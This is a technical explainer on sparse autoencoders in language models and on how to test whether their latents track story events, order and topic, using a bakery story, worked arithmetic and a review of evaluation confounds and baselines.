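# Do sparse autoencoder latents track narrative and temporal structure in language models?

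## Sparse autoencoders, token sequences and story structure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. In a language model, it takes the vector of numbers the model computes at each word or piece of a word and rewrites it as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. People can often say what a unit responds to, which they can rarely do for the raw numbers. Examples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) include a unit for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M and a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

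The underlying technique, sparse dictionary learning, dates back to vision research in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used it to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 units. A year later, OpenAI applied an SAE with 16 million units to GPT-4. The literature has grown quickly since then. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

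Most of that work looks at one token at a time. But a text has people who reappear, scenes that end, and events that cause later events, and a model must track some of this to continue a story well. Whether SAE latents show this structure is a separate question, and testing it properly requires some technical tools.

### From text to activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The following story has 77 words, or roughly 90 tokens.

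> Ruth locked the bakery at six and dropped the only key into her coat pocket. It was raining, so at the bus stop she gave the coat to her brother Owen. The next morning Ruth stood at the bakery door and emptied her bag onto the step. "Where is the key?" the baker asked. Ruth rang Owen. He was on a train to the coast with the coat across his knees. The bakery stayed shut all day.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer in a stack then takes the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and they point out that whatever a layer adds stays until a later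 layer removes it. The vector at one token position and one layer is an activation. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Transformers alternate two kinds of layer. The feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so all traffic between positions goes through the attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the vector at the current position and at every earlier one by a matrix V, which picks out what to pass on. It takes a weighted sum of the results, where the weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i draws on position j. Then it multiplies that sum by a second matrix O and adds the outcome to the residual stream at position i:

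change in xᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The sixth sentence opens with "He", which as a vocabulary entry is only a male pronoun. An attention head that puts most of its weight on "Owen", two tokens back, can copy information about Owen into the activation at "He". Another head can attend to the coat in the second sentence. By the middle layers, the activation at "He" may therefore hold much information that the word itself does not supply.

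In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the activation at one token onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. This figure means little without the baseline they plot beside it, because 500 vectors would capture part of almost any vector. Their other measurements also suggest that activations depend on context, since the activations had clearly more structure over time than an artificial signal whose statistics stay constant.

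### Features as directions

Searching an activation for a feature requires a guess about how the model stores it. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as that the text is in French, that the current word is a name, or perhaps that the bakery is shut. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave two main reasons to expect this. Arithmetic on word vectors seemed to work, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". Neural networks also consist mostly of linear functions, which can read a feature most easily if it is stored as a direction. The paper also explained how a model could store more features than it has dimensions,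 which it called superposition. The directions need only be nearly at right angles, and they seldom interfere if few features occur at once. In the paper's smallest demonstration, a network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When they became sparse, it represented more of them, using directions that were no longer all at right angles.

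A true feature basis would be the one correct list of such directions. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) state the assumption that there are m ground-truth features, each with a vector f, and that any activation is approximately α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₘfₘ, where no coefficient is negative and all but a few are zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) require such a list to be unique and complete, with entries that do not break down into smaller ones. Researchers disagree about whether any list meets these requirements.

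Counterexamples have refuted the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction. Those listed by Lee and colleagues include days of the week, which models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which they arrange in a spiral. Many other features do behave at least approximately like directions, and whether a feature does can depend on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout separated black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but it separated "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. A researcher looking for plot in activations could likewise miss it by defining it in terms that don't match how the model represents it.

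### How an SAE encodes one token

An SAE tries to find the directions without labels, from activations alone. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E and adds a bias e, which gives every unit in the dictionary a score. A sparsity rule σ sets most scores to zero. What remains is the code z. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each unit, called a latent, has an activation value (one entry in z) and a decoder direction (one column of D). Only a small share of a dictionary's latents are active at once. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained have between 768 and 98,304 latents, with about 35 to 44 active on an average token. Training adjusts E, D and the biases to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² across hundreds of millions of tokens.

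The versions of the SAE differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Bricken and colleagues set negative scores to zero and added an L1 penalty to the loss, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). A larger λ gives codes with fewer active latents and worse reconstruction. The penalty also pushes every value down, including those of latents that ought to be on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI work on GPT-4, replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs only the squared error. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a comma or the most informative word in a paragraph. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens. Their SAEs used a single latent on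 some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because a token's code should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch. A fourth rule, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have two numbers, the first for "bakery" and the second for "shut", and let x = (3.1, 3.9). The dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To keep things short, the encoder uses these same directions and all biases are zero. The scores are:

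- latent 1: 3.1
- latent 2: 3.9
- latent 3: 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98

TopK with k = 1 keeps only the third, so the code is (0, 0, 4.98). The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The squared error is 0.02, less than 0.1% of the squared length of x.

Under the L1 loss with λ = 0.1, the code (3.1, 3.9, 0) rebuilds x exactly and has a loss of 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70. The code (0, 0, 4.98) is slightly inaccurate but has a lower loss of 0.02 + 0.498, or about 0.518. The penalty also shrinks the third value, because lowering it from 4.98 to 4.93 reduces the loss a little further, to 0.515, even though the reconstruction gets worse.

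Both rules favour the third latent, which represents "shut bakery". If the model stores "bakery" and "shut" as two features, the SAE has merged them. Leask and colleagues describe the same outcome with colours and shapes, where a large dictionary can use nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" even though six latents for the separate colours and shapes would be enough.

Real reconstructions are also far less accurate than this one. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The latents don't capture whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could include some of the model's information about a story.

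### Latents and features

Many papers use "feature" for both a property of the model and a unit in the autoencoder's dictionary. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, explicitly use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a latent as a learned component with an activation pattern and a decoder direction, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that latents may capture. They also prove that two latents can share a direction and never fire on the same token, or have unrelated directions and always fire together. The activation pattern is more relevant to questions about time because it gives each latent a value at every token, and so a curve over the text.

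Such a curve can mislead, because latents differ from features in systematic ways. In feature splitting, a general latent is replaced by specialised ones as the dictionary grows, so a "punctuation mark" latent becomes separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. One SAE trained on a small model of children's stories had a latent for female words and names, and in a larger dictionary that latent stopped firing on "Lily" because another latent had come to represent the name. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent. In a story, the model might represent "bakery" steadily from the first sentence to the last, but if separate latents handle "bakery door" and "shut bakery", each will turn on and off.

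Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce these failures by nesting dictionaries inside one another. Each dictionary adds latents to the previous one and must rebuild the activation on its own, and the loss sums the errors at every size. This pushes general properties into the early latents and leaves specific ones to the later latents, but slightly reduces accuracy.

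### Three scales of structure in a story

Temporal structure means any dependence on what came earlier in the text, and it exists at several scales. The shortest scale is the phrase. After "gave the coat to", a reader expects a recipient, and "her brother Owen" supplies one. Such dependencies span a few tokens and occur in non-narrative text, such as tax forms, as much as in stories.

Events are longer. The first two sentences of the bakery story describe one event, set in a single evening. "The next morning" begins another, with a new time and a new problem. The point between the two events is an event boundary. Some readers would mark a second boundary where the story moves to the train. The people and the bakery carry over from one event to the next, but the rain and the bus stop do not.

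The story as a whole has narrative structure in the full sense, with agents and causally linked events in an order that matters. The bakery stays shut because the key is in the coat and Owen has the coat. The baker's question comes forty words after the key went into the pocket, and no sentence in between mentions the key. If Ruth had given the coat away before locking up, the story would have the same people and objects, but the bakery would have opened on time.

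Different latents could in principle track different parts of this story. A latent for bakeries might fire only on the word "bakery" each of the three times it occurs, or it might stay active throughout, which would make it a lasting signal. Another might switch off at "The next morning", which would suggest that it follows event boundaries. A third might become active when the coat changes hands and stay active until the end, but never become active in the version where Ruth locks up afterwards. That latent would depend on the order and causes of events.

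A standard SAE could in principle capture any of this. It encodes each token's activation separately, which Lubana and colleagues interpret as an assumption that latents are independent over time, but attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into that activation. The early SAEs, however, were trained on short stretches of text. Gao and colleagues used stretches of 64 tokens, and one starting at "Ruth locked" would end at about the phone call. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues were trained on at most 128 tokens at a time, which is long enough for the bakery story but too short for a page of a novel.

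The empirical question is whether an SAE's latents follow the topics, events, speakers and chain of causes as a text unfolds, or mostly respond to the current word.

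## Deciding what would count as evidence

The claim that SAE latents track narrative could mean at least four things, from weakest to strongest: that activations carry temporal structure, that a standard SAE's latents expose this structure, that the model uses the information in those latents, or that the latents are the true units of the model's representation. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one may not establish the next.

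### Four claims of rising strength

Researchers can test whether activations carry temporal structure without using an SAE. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation as input, to recover something about the earlier text that the current word does not supply. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) used such probes on coherent and incoherent versions of stories. The probes distinguished the two versions with about 80% accuracy at the last token of the critical sentence, but accuracy fell sharply by the last token of the story, especially in smaller models. The information may have faded, or it may have stayed at the earlier position, where attention heads could still access it. A probe's failure at one position is therefore weak evidence that activations lack temporal structure, but failure at every position and layer would be strong evidence. The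 context measurements by Lubana and colleagues also suggest that activations carry temporal structure in general, but the results would be much the same for a text with no plot.

The claim that latents expose the structure is harder to support. It is strengthened if a few latents, chosen on one set of stories, also mark the events in new stories that use different words, and weakened if a probe can find the events in the activations but no small group of latents can. How small the group must be is partly a choice. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, trains classifiers on the one, two or five latents most relevant to a concept. If one latent fails and five succeed, the SAE has probably split the concept across several latents. If the classifier needs thousands, the latents still hold the information but are hardly easier to read than the raw activation.

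A latent can also track a story without the model using it. Ablation tests this by switching latents off. After the bakery story, a model that continues "The key was in the" should give "coat" a high probability. If certain latents carry the key's location, ablating them should lower that probability more than ablating the same number of random latents, and should do little harm to predictions on text without a story. Equal harm to predictions on all text would count against the claim. Results may also depend on the choice of SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), ablating a latent could destroy the model's prediction of that latent's word under one family of SAEs, while under another family a replacement took over almost immediately.

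If latents are the true units, separate training runs should produce the same ones. EleutherAI, a research group, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and they shared about 53% of their latents. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so a latent can be meaningful even if another training run doesn't find it. Another test builds artificial activations from known features and checks whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the same holds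 for language models, a common word is more likely to get its own latent than a rare kind of event.

### Topic, event and order

A latent that stays active through a story may be marking its topic, one of its events, or something that depends on the order of events. Reordering the sentences can separate these. Consider two versions of a very short story:

> Ruth emptied the coat. Ruth put the key in the coat. Owen took the coat.

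> Ruth put the key in the coat. Ruth emptied the coat. Owen took the coat.

In the first version Owen leaves with the key, and in the second he does not. Three hypothetical latents would respond as follows:

| What the latent marks | Coat emptied first | Key put in first |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: the coat | All three sentences | All three sentences |
| Event: putting the key away | Second sentence | First sentence |
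| Order: Owen has the key | Third sentence | No sentence |

The topic latent doesn't respond to the change, and the event latent activates at its sentence's new position. Each latent's average over the story is about the same in both versions, so a researcher who looks only at averages cannot tell the two latents apart. The latent for Owen having the key has a different value in the last sentence of each version, even though that sentence has the same words at the same positions and the text before it contains the same words in a different order.

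A simpler explanation is that the latent differs between the two versions because it merely carries over the previous sentence, which is about the key in one version and the emptying in the other. Replacing "emptied" with "washed" tests this, because washing the coat leaves the key with Owen in either order. A latent that tracks where the key is should then stay the same across the two versions, while one that carries over the previous sentence should still change.

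Researchers already use reordering with other measures. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shuffled the sentences of documents and found that a model's internal activations separated shuffled from intact text more clearly as the amount of shuffling rose. Shuffling leaves word counts unchanged, so the activations held information about order. But the method needs texts whose order matters. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), reversing the sentences of narrative explanations made them harder for a language model to predict. Reversing explanations filled in from a template made them slightly easier to predict in one dataset, because they were essentially lists. If a latent doesn't respond to reordering a list, that isn't evidence that it fails to track narrative.

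A signal can also differ between intact and shuffled text without following the direction of events. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026) compared an order-dependent correlation with its values when the events were randomly shuffled. In one analysis, the correlation was 0.684 for the narrated order and 0.672 for the exact reverse, and both were higher than for the shuffles (p = 0.002 for each). A signal that depends only on which events are next to each other will pass such a test in either direction. Testing claims about cause and effect therefore requires reversed text as well as shuffled text.

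### Scoring a latent against an event

Suppose that each word and punctuation mark in the following story is one token:

> Ruth baked, Owen ate. Rain fell, roads flooded.

The story has 12 tokens. Event A, the meal, covers tokens 1 to 6, and event B, the flood, covers tokens 7 to 12. Precision and recall measure how well a latent matches event A. Precision is the fraction of the tokens on which the latent fires that are in event A. Recall is the fraction of event A's tokens on which the latent fires.

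| Latent | Fires on tokens | Precision for A | Recall for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Latent 1 covers the event exactly. Latent 2 fires only on "baked" and "ate", so it has high precision but misses most of the event. It could be a latent for verbs about food. Its low recall doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the meal, because other latents may cover the remaining tokens as a result of splitting or absorption. Latent 3 fires on the punctuation. Its precision of 0.5 is what random firing would give, since event A makes up half the story.

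Recall alone doesn't distinguish latent 2 from latent 3, and a latent that fired on every token would have perfect recall. The usual combined score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Latent 2 has an F1 of 0.5 and latent 3 has an F1 of 0.4, which are similar scores for a food detector and a punctuation detector. It's better to report precision and recall separately, along with the share of tokens that belong to the event.

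Even latent 1 has not been shown to track narrative. It might respond to the meal, the topic of food, or the first half of any short text. If the sentences are swapped, a latent for the meal will activate on tokens 7 to 12, while a latent for early positions will activate on the same positions as before. Distinguishing the meal from food in general requires another story, with either two separate meals or talk about food in which nobody eats.

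Its perfect score could also be luck. There are 924 ways to choose six tokens out of 12. If a dictionary had 24,576 latents and each fired on six of the 12 tokens at random, about 27 would match event A exactly. Real latents do not fire at random, but a search through that many can still turn up chance matches, so researchers should choose latents on one set of stories and score them on another.

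### Confounds and their controls

Vocabulary is the most obvious confound, because different events are described with different words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of the tokens that activated each latent most strongly into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes small effects, but in the 14 settings of their main results, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect. For the latents that did not respond, they used a language model to write counterexamples: ordinary text that triggered the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 latents they tested this way met their definition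 of a reasoning latent.

Ma and colleagues used a strict definition, and their results leave open whether groups of latents represent reasoning together. An insertion test shows only that certain words are enough to activate a latent, so the paraphrases are needed to show whether the latent depends on those words. Their scoring method would not suit narrative. They scored each 64-token text by the latent's highest value on any token, so a latent that fires once can score the same as one that stays active throughout.

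For stories, a stronger control changes the words and keeps the plot. Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026), in *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, made such texts to train a model of story similarity. They used a language model to expand each five-sentence story and then condense it into five new sentences, called a "narrative twin". The model also wrote a distractor, which changed the main event and kept the rest similar. A latent that tracks the plot should activate similarly on a story and its twin, and differently on the distractor. Twins often share names, so the names should be changed too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found that, in GPT-2 Small, 91% of the latents that respond to a single vocabulary item are in layer 0, so a search for latents that track events should focus on later layers.

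A latent that tracks punctuation can appear to track narrative. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for latents whose average activation rose with a passage's narrativity. In the model Gemma-2-2B, a latent with the automatic label "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. This may be because the stories had shorter sentences and more dialogue than the other passages, which could be tested by matching texts for sentence length and punctuation. Excluding all punctuation tokens could remove relevant information, because a model could store information about an event at the full stop that ends it. If a latent is more active at full stops that end events than at full stops within events, it carries information beyond punctuation.

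Token position is a confound because stories usually tell events in order, so later events appear later in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies some latents that track position among those that fire on a large share of tokens. Models can also use position to answer questions that seem to be about plot. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. For passages far apart, the models were right at least 70% of the time. Accuracy did not drop significantly when the novel was shuffled in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed most of the plot. The models relied on a one-dimensional signal of when a passage had occurred, which a single attention head retrieved.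 A latent that carried this signal would separate early events from late ones in any text. Researchers can test for this by moving the same event to different positions, for instance by adding unrelated text before the story.

Genre is harder to control for, because whether a text is a story depends partly on its genre. A latent may distinguish novels from legal contracts by style alone, without tracking events. Liu and colleagues checked their selected components within single genres. The correlations with narrativity shrank to between 0.10 and 0.21 for fables, where the scores vary little, and to between 0.34 and 0.45 for historical texts. So genre accounts for some of the overall correlation but probably not all of it. Comparing moments within one passage controls for genre more fully, because the genre stays constant from one sentence to the next.

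Spliced texts create a different difficulty. Joining pieces of separate documents puts boundaries at known positions, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses sentences from different documents as a control for continuity. But the topic, names and style all change where the pieces meet, so a latent that reacts there may be detecting a new document and may never react to "The next morning" in the bakery story. Evidence about event boundaries should therefore come from continuous stories. Where splicing is unavoidable, both pieces can come from the same story, so that the characters and style carry over.

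### Baselines

Raw activations provide two comparisons. A probe on the whole activation shows how much information was available to the SAE. If the probe detects event boundaries and the latents don't, the SAE has lost or scattered the information. A probe on one coordinate of the activation shows how well a researcher could do without an SAE. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for probes on single coordinates, averaged over tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. All their SAEs did significantly better. None of the tasks concerned events, so the result is weak evidence about stories, but the same comparison would work for stories too.

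Comparison with random latents tests whether training the dictionary made a difference. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a classifier had to recognise concepts from a few latents, the baselines scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs 0.72. One baseline was not fully frozen, because each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, which permits a turn of up to 37 degrees. Still, a narrative latent from an ordinary SAE should clearly beat the best latent found by searching equally many candidates in a baseline of this kind.

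A third baseline replaces the language model with an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the label to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

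A likely reason is that a random model still passes on the identity of the current token. Latents for single tokens are easy to label, and an SAE can find them even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They conclude only that high label scores fail to demonstrate learned features, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

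Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more tests. SAEs from the trained model had only slightly better label scores than SAEs from the random model, but were much better at isolating known concepts. Some of this advantage came from the language model, since probes on the raw activations reached 94% for the trained model and 84% for the random one. On the random model, though, the SAEs did about as well as the raw activations or worse, so they had not exposed anything further.

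The random model is also useful for questions about time. Its attention heads still mix earlier tokens into the current activation, and with small random weights they compute something close to an average of the preceding text, which changes slowly. Latents might therefore stay active for many tokens without any learned representation of a story. A study of lasting signals should make the same measurement on the trained and random models and report the difference.

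### What an automatic label can hide

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, shows two automatic labels for latent 6435 at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the latent as responding to storytelling elements, "particularly the overarching structure and themes known as a 'narrative'". GPT-4o mini described it as responding to occurrences of the term "narrative". The first label suggests that the latent tracks story structure, while the second suggests that it detects a word.

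The other data on the page fit a word detector better. The latent is active on 0.017% of tokens, or about one in 5,900. If it stayed active throughout stories, stories would have to be extremely rare in the web text on which Neuronpedia ran it. The next words it promotes most include "narratives", "arcs" and "storylines", which are typical of a review or an essay about stories and don't appear in the bakery story. "Arcs" also often directly follows "narrative".

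A standard label test might not show whether a latent tracks story structure or just the word "narrative". In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a judge sees ten random passages and four from texts that activate the latent, and uses the label to pick out the ones that activate it. Few random passages discuss storytelling, so either label could score well. The informative cases are a story that lacks the word "narrative" and a political article that contains it. If the latent fires only on the article, the label about story structure is wrong.

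### Where labels for story structure come from

To score latents against events, someone must decide where the events are. The most direct method is human event segmentation, in which readers mark the points where one event ends and another begins. Readers disagree about how finely to divide a story, so some may mark a boundary at Owen's train and others may not. In a related task, Sterner and colleagues asked people to pick the most important sentence in five-sentence stories, and the rankings from two groups of five readers correlated at only 0.50. A latent that matches one reader's boundaries imperfectly may match another's better. One remedy is to score latents against the share of readers who marked each point, so that a latent loses little for missing a boundary that few readers marked.

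Rated passages are easier to collect in large numbers. The NarraDetect dataset that Liu and colleagues use, for example, has scores for agents, events and setting in passages of about 100 words. A score for a whole passage can show that a latent is more active in stories, but not whether the latent changes when an event ends. Such scores also have the same problem with genre.

Generated stories give exact event boundaries because the researcher can instruct a language model to write a fixed sequence of events. But the model may begin each event with a stock phrase such as "The next morning", or make all events about the same length. A latent that responds to the phrase, or to token position, would then appear to detect every boundary. Varying the openings and lengths reduces this risk, and human readers can check whether the boundaries fall where the instructions put them.

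## Why training token by token could hide temporal structure

When a latent fires on only part of a passage, the gaps may reflect how the model represents the text, or they may come from how the SAE was trained. An informal argument from 2024 supports the second explanation. A model's activations for a text form a table with one row per token, and a standard SAE treats the rows as unrelated samples. But neighboring rows are related, because many properties, such as language, setting or speaker, belong to a whole stretch of text. For example, if one token is in the middle of a long English passage, the next can't be in the middle of a long Chinese one.

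### Spurious localization

Suppose that a single latent represents the property "this scene is about a bakery". Let a be the strength of the property in the activation at one token, and f the latent's value there. If the decoder direction has length 1 and no other latent overlaps with it, the latent's share of the L1 loss is:

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative is zero at f = a − λ/2. Latents cannot be negative, so the best value is f = max(0, a − λ/2). With λ = 1, the latent stays off unless the strength is above 0.5. Suppose that the strength varies over the first four words of the bakery story:

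| Token | Strength a | Latent value f |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.4 | 0 |
| locked | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.45 | 0 |
| bakery | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The property is present at all four tokens, but the latent is off at two of them. This is the spurious localization described in the 2024 argument. Someone reading the texts that activate the latent could easily label it "bakery scenes", but that label wouldn't explain why it fires on "locked" and not on "the". They might conclude instead that it detects content words.

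An autoencoder that could set one value for all four tokens and incur the penalty only once would reach a total loss of 0.71 instead of 1.46, with a best value of about 0.49. It would need to use information from earlier tokens, and its latents would then activate only at changes, such as a switch from English to Cantonese.

Other sparsity rules leave similar gaps. JumpReLU SAEs train with a fixed penalty for each active latent, whatever its value. With a penalty of 0.25, activating the latent lowers the loss only if a² is above 0.25, so the four values become 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.9. The active values no longer shrink, but the latent is still off at the same two tokens.

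TopK has no penalty, but latents compete for a limited number of places. In the next example k = 2, and the bakery latent has the same score at every token:

| Token | Score of the bakery latent | Two highest other scores | Value of the bakery latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0 |
| locked | 0.6 | 1.1, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| the | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| bakery | 0.6 | 1.4, 0.9 | 0 |

The latent now switches on and off even though the model represents the scene with constant strength. It is off at the word "bakery" itself because two more specific latents score higher there.

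The penalty alone doesn't bias SAEs against properties that last. A latent for a long passage incurs the penalty at many tokens, but it also reduces the error at many tokens. With λ = 1, a property of strength 0.7 gets a value of 0.2 whether it lasts for one token or a thousand. Lasting properties are at a disadvantage only if they are weaker at each token than local ones, or if their strength varies more around the threshold.

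Signals of temporal structure may well be weaker than the identity of the current word. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. They hypothesize that this is because the training data are unbalanced, since single words and word pairs recur far more often than any specific wider context. According to an online summary of the paper, the part of the activation that encodes the current token is prominent even in Gemma 2B. Dooms and Wilhelm propose adding a lookup table with a vector for each vocabulary item, so that latents no longer have to reconstruct the word. This made the latents more complex, even though the SAE still encoded each token separately. Encoding tokens separately is therefore not the only reason latents track single words, and an SAE with a memory might still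 have some latents that do so.

### The training loss as a prior

Lubana and colleagues turn the complaint about separate tokens into a formal result. They read the SAE's loss as a Bayesian estimate, which looks for the codes that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, times the prior probability of the codes. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

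−log P(z | x) = −log P(x | z) − log P(z) + constant

The squared error plays the part of the first term, and the sparsity penalty plays the part of the second. Training adds up the penalty R over all T tokens, and a sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities. The implied prior is therefore:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

According to the independence proposition, the prior treats the codes at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. The proposition covers SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. BatchTopK fits the independence assumption less well than the others because it fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, so extra latents on one token leave fewer for the rest. The proof therefore replaces the fixed total with a penalty for each active latent.

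For a single latent with λ = 1, the values (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0) on two consecutive tokens have the same prior density, proportional to e^−0.8, so the prior does not favour a steady signal over a brief one. Under TopK, the implied prior makes every set of K latents equally likely at each token, regardless of which were active before. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and K = 64, two neighbouring tokens would share only 0.25 active latents on average under this prior.

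The prior also implies that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position, and a TopK SAE fixes that number outright. Lubana and colleagues think this assumption conflicts with how a model processes text. If information accumulates over a text, late tokens should need more latents than early ones, and a fixed number will eventually be too small.

### When nearby activations get different latents

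The preprint by Lubana and colleagues also includes a support-switching proposition, which the version published at ICLR 2026 leaves out, about what happens when the budget K is too small. It assumes that activations lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. The local dimension m(x) is the number of independent directions in which an activation at point x can move while staying on the surface. Under this assumption, if K is no larger than m(x) and the SAE's error is low, then some activations near x have different sets of active latents.

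If the SAE used the same K latents for all the nearby points, its reconstructions would all lie in a K-dimensional region, because the decoder is linear. When the activations fill more dimensions than that, some of them lie outside the region and the error is high. To keep the error low, the SAE must use other latents for some of the points.

With K = 1, a small change in the activation can switch which latent is active and so replace the whole code. The dictionary from the first toy case had directions (1, 0) for "bakery", (0, 1) for "shut" and (0.6, 0.8) for the combination. The activation (4, 2.1) gives the first latent a score of 4 and the third a score of 4.08, so the third is active. The nearby activation (4, 1.9) gives them scores of 4 and 3.92, so the first is active instead.

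These reconstructions are poor, and a larger dictionary would improve them but cause more switches between latents. Latents at every 10 degrees between "bakery" and "shut" would keep the squared error below 1% of the activation's squared length. But as an activation turned smoothly from one direction to the other, ten latents would activate in succession, so one gradual change in the model's representation would look like ten separate features.

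The proposition should exclude the case K = m(x). Its proof assumes that K is strictly smaller than m(x), and the proposition is false when they are equal. For example, with K = 2, the latents for "bakery" and "shut" can reconstruct every positive two-number activation exactly, and the same two latents are always active.

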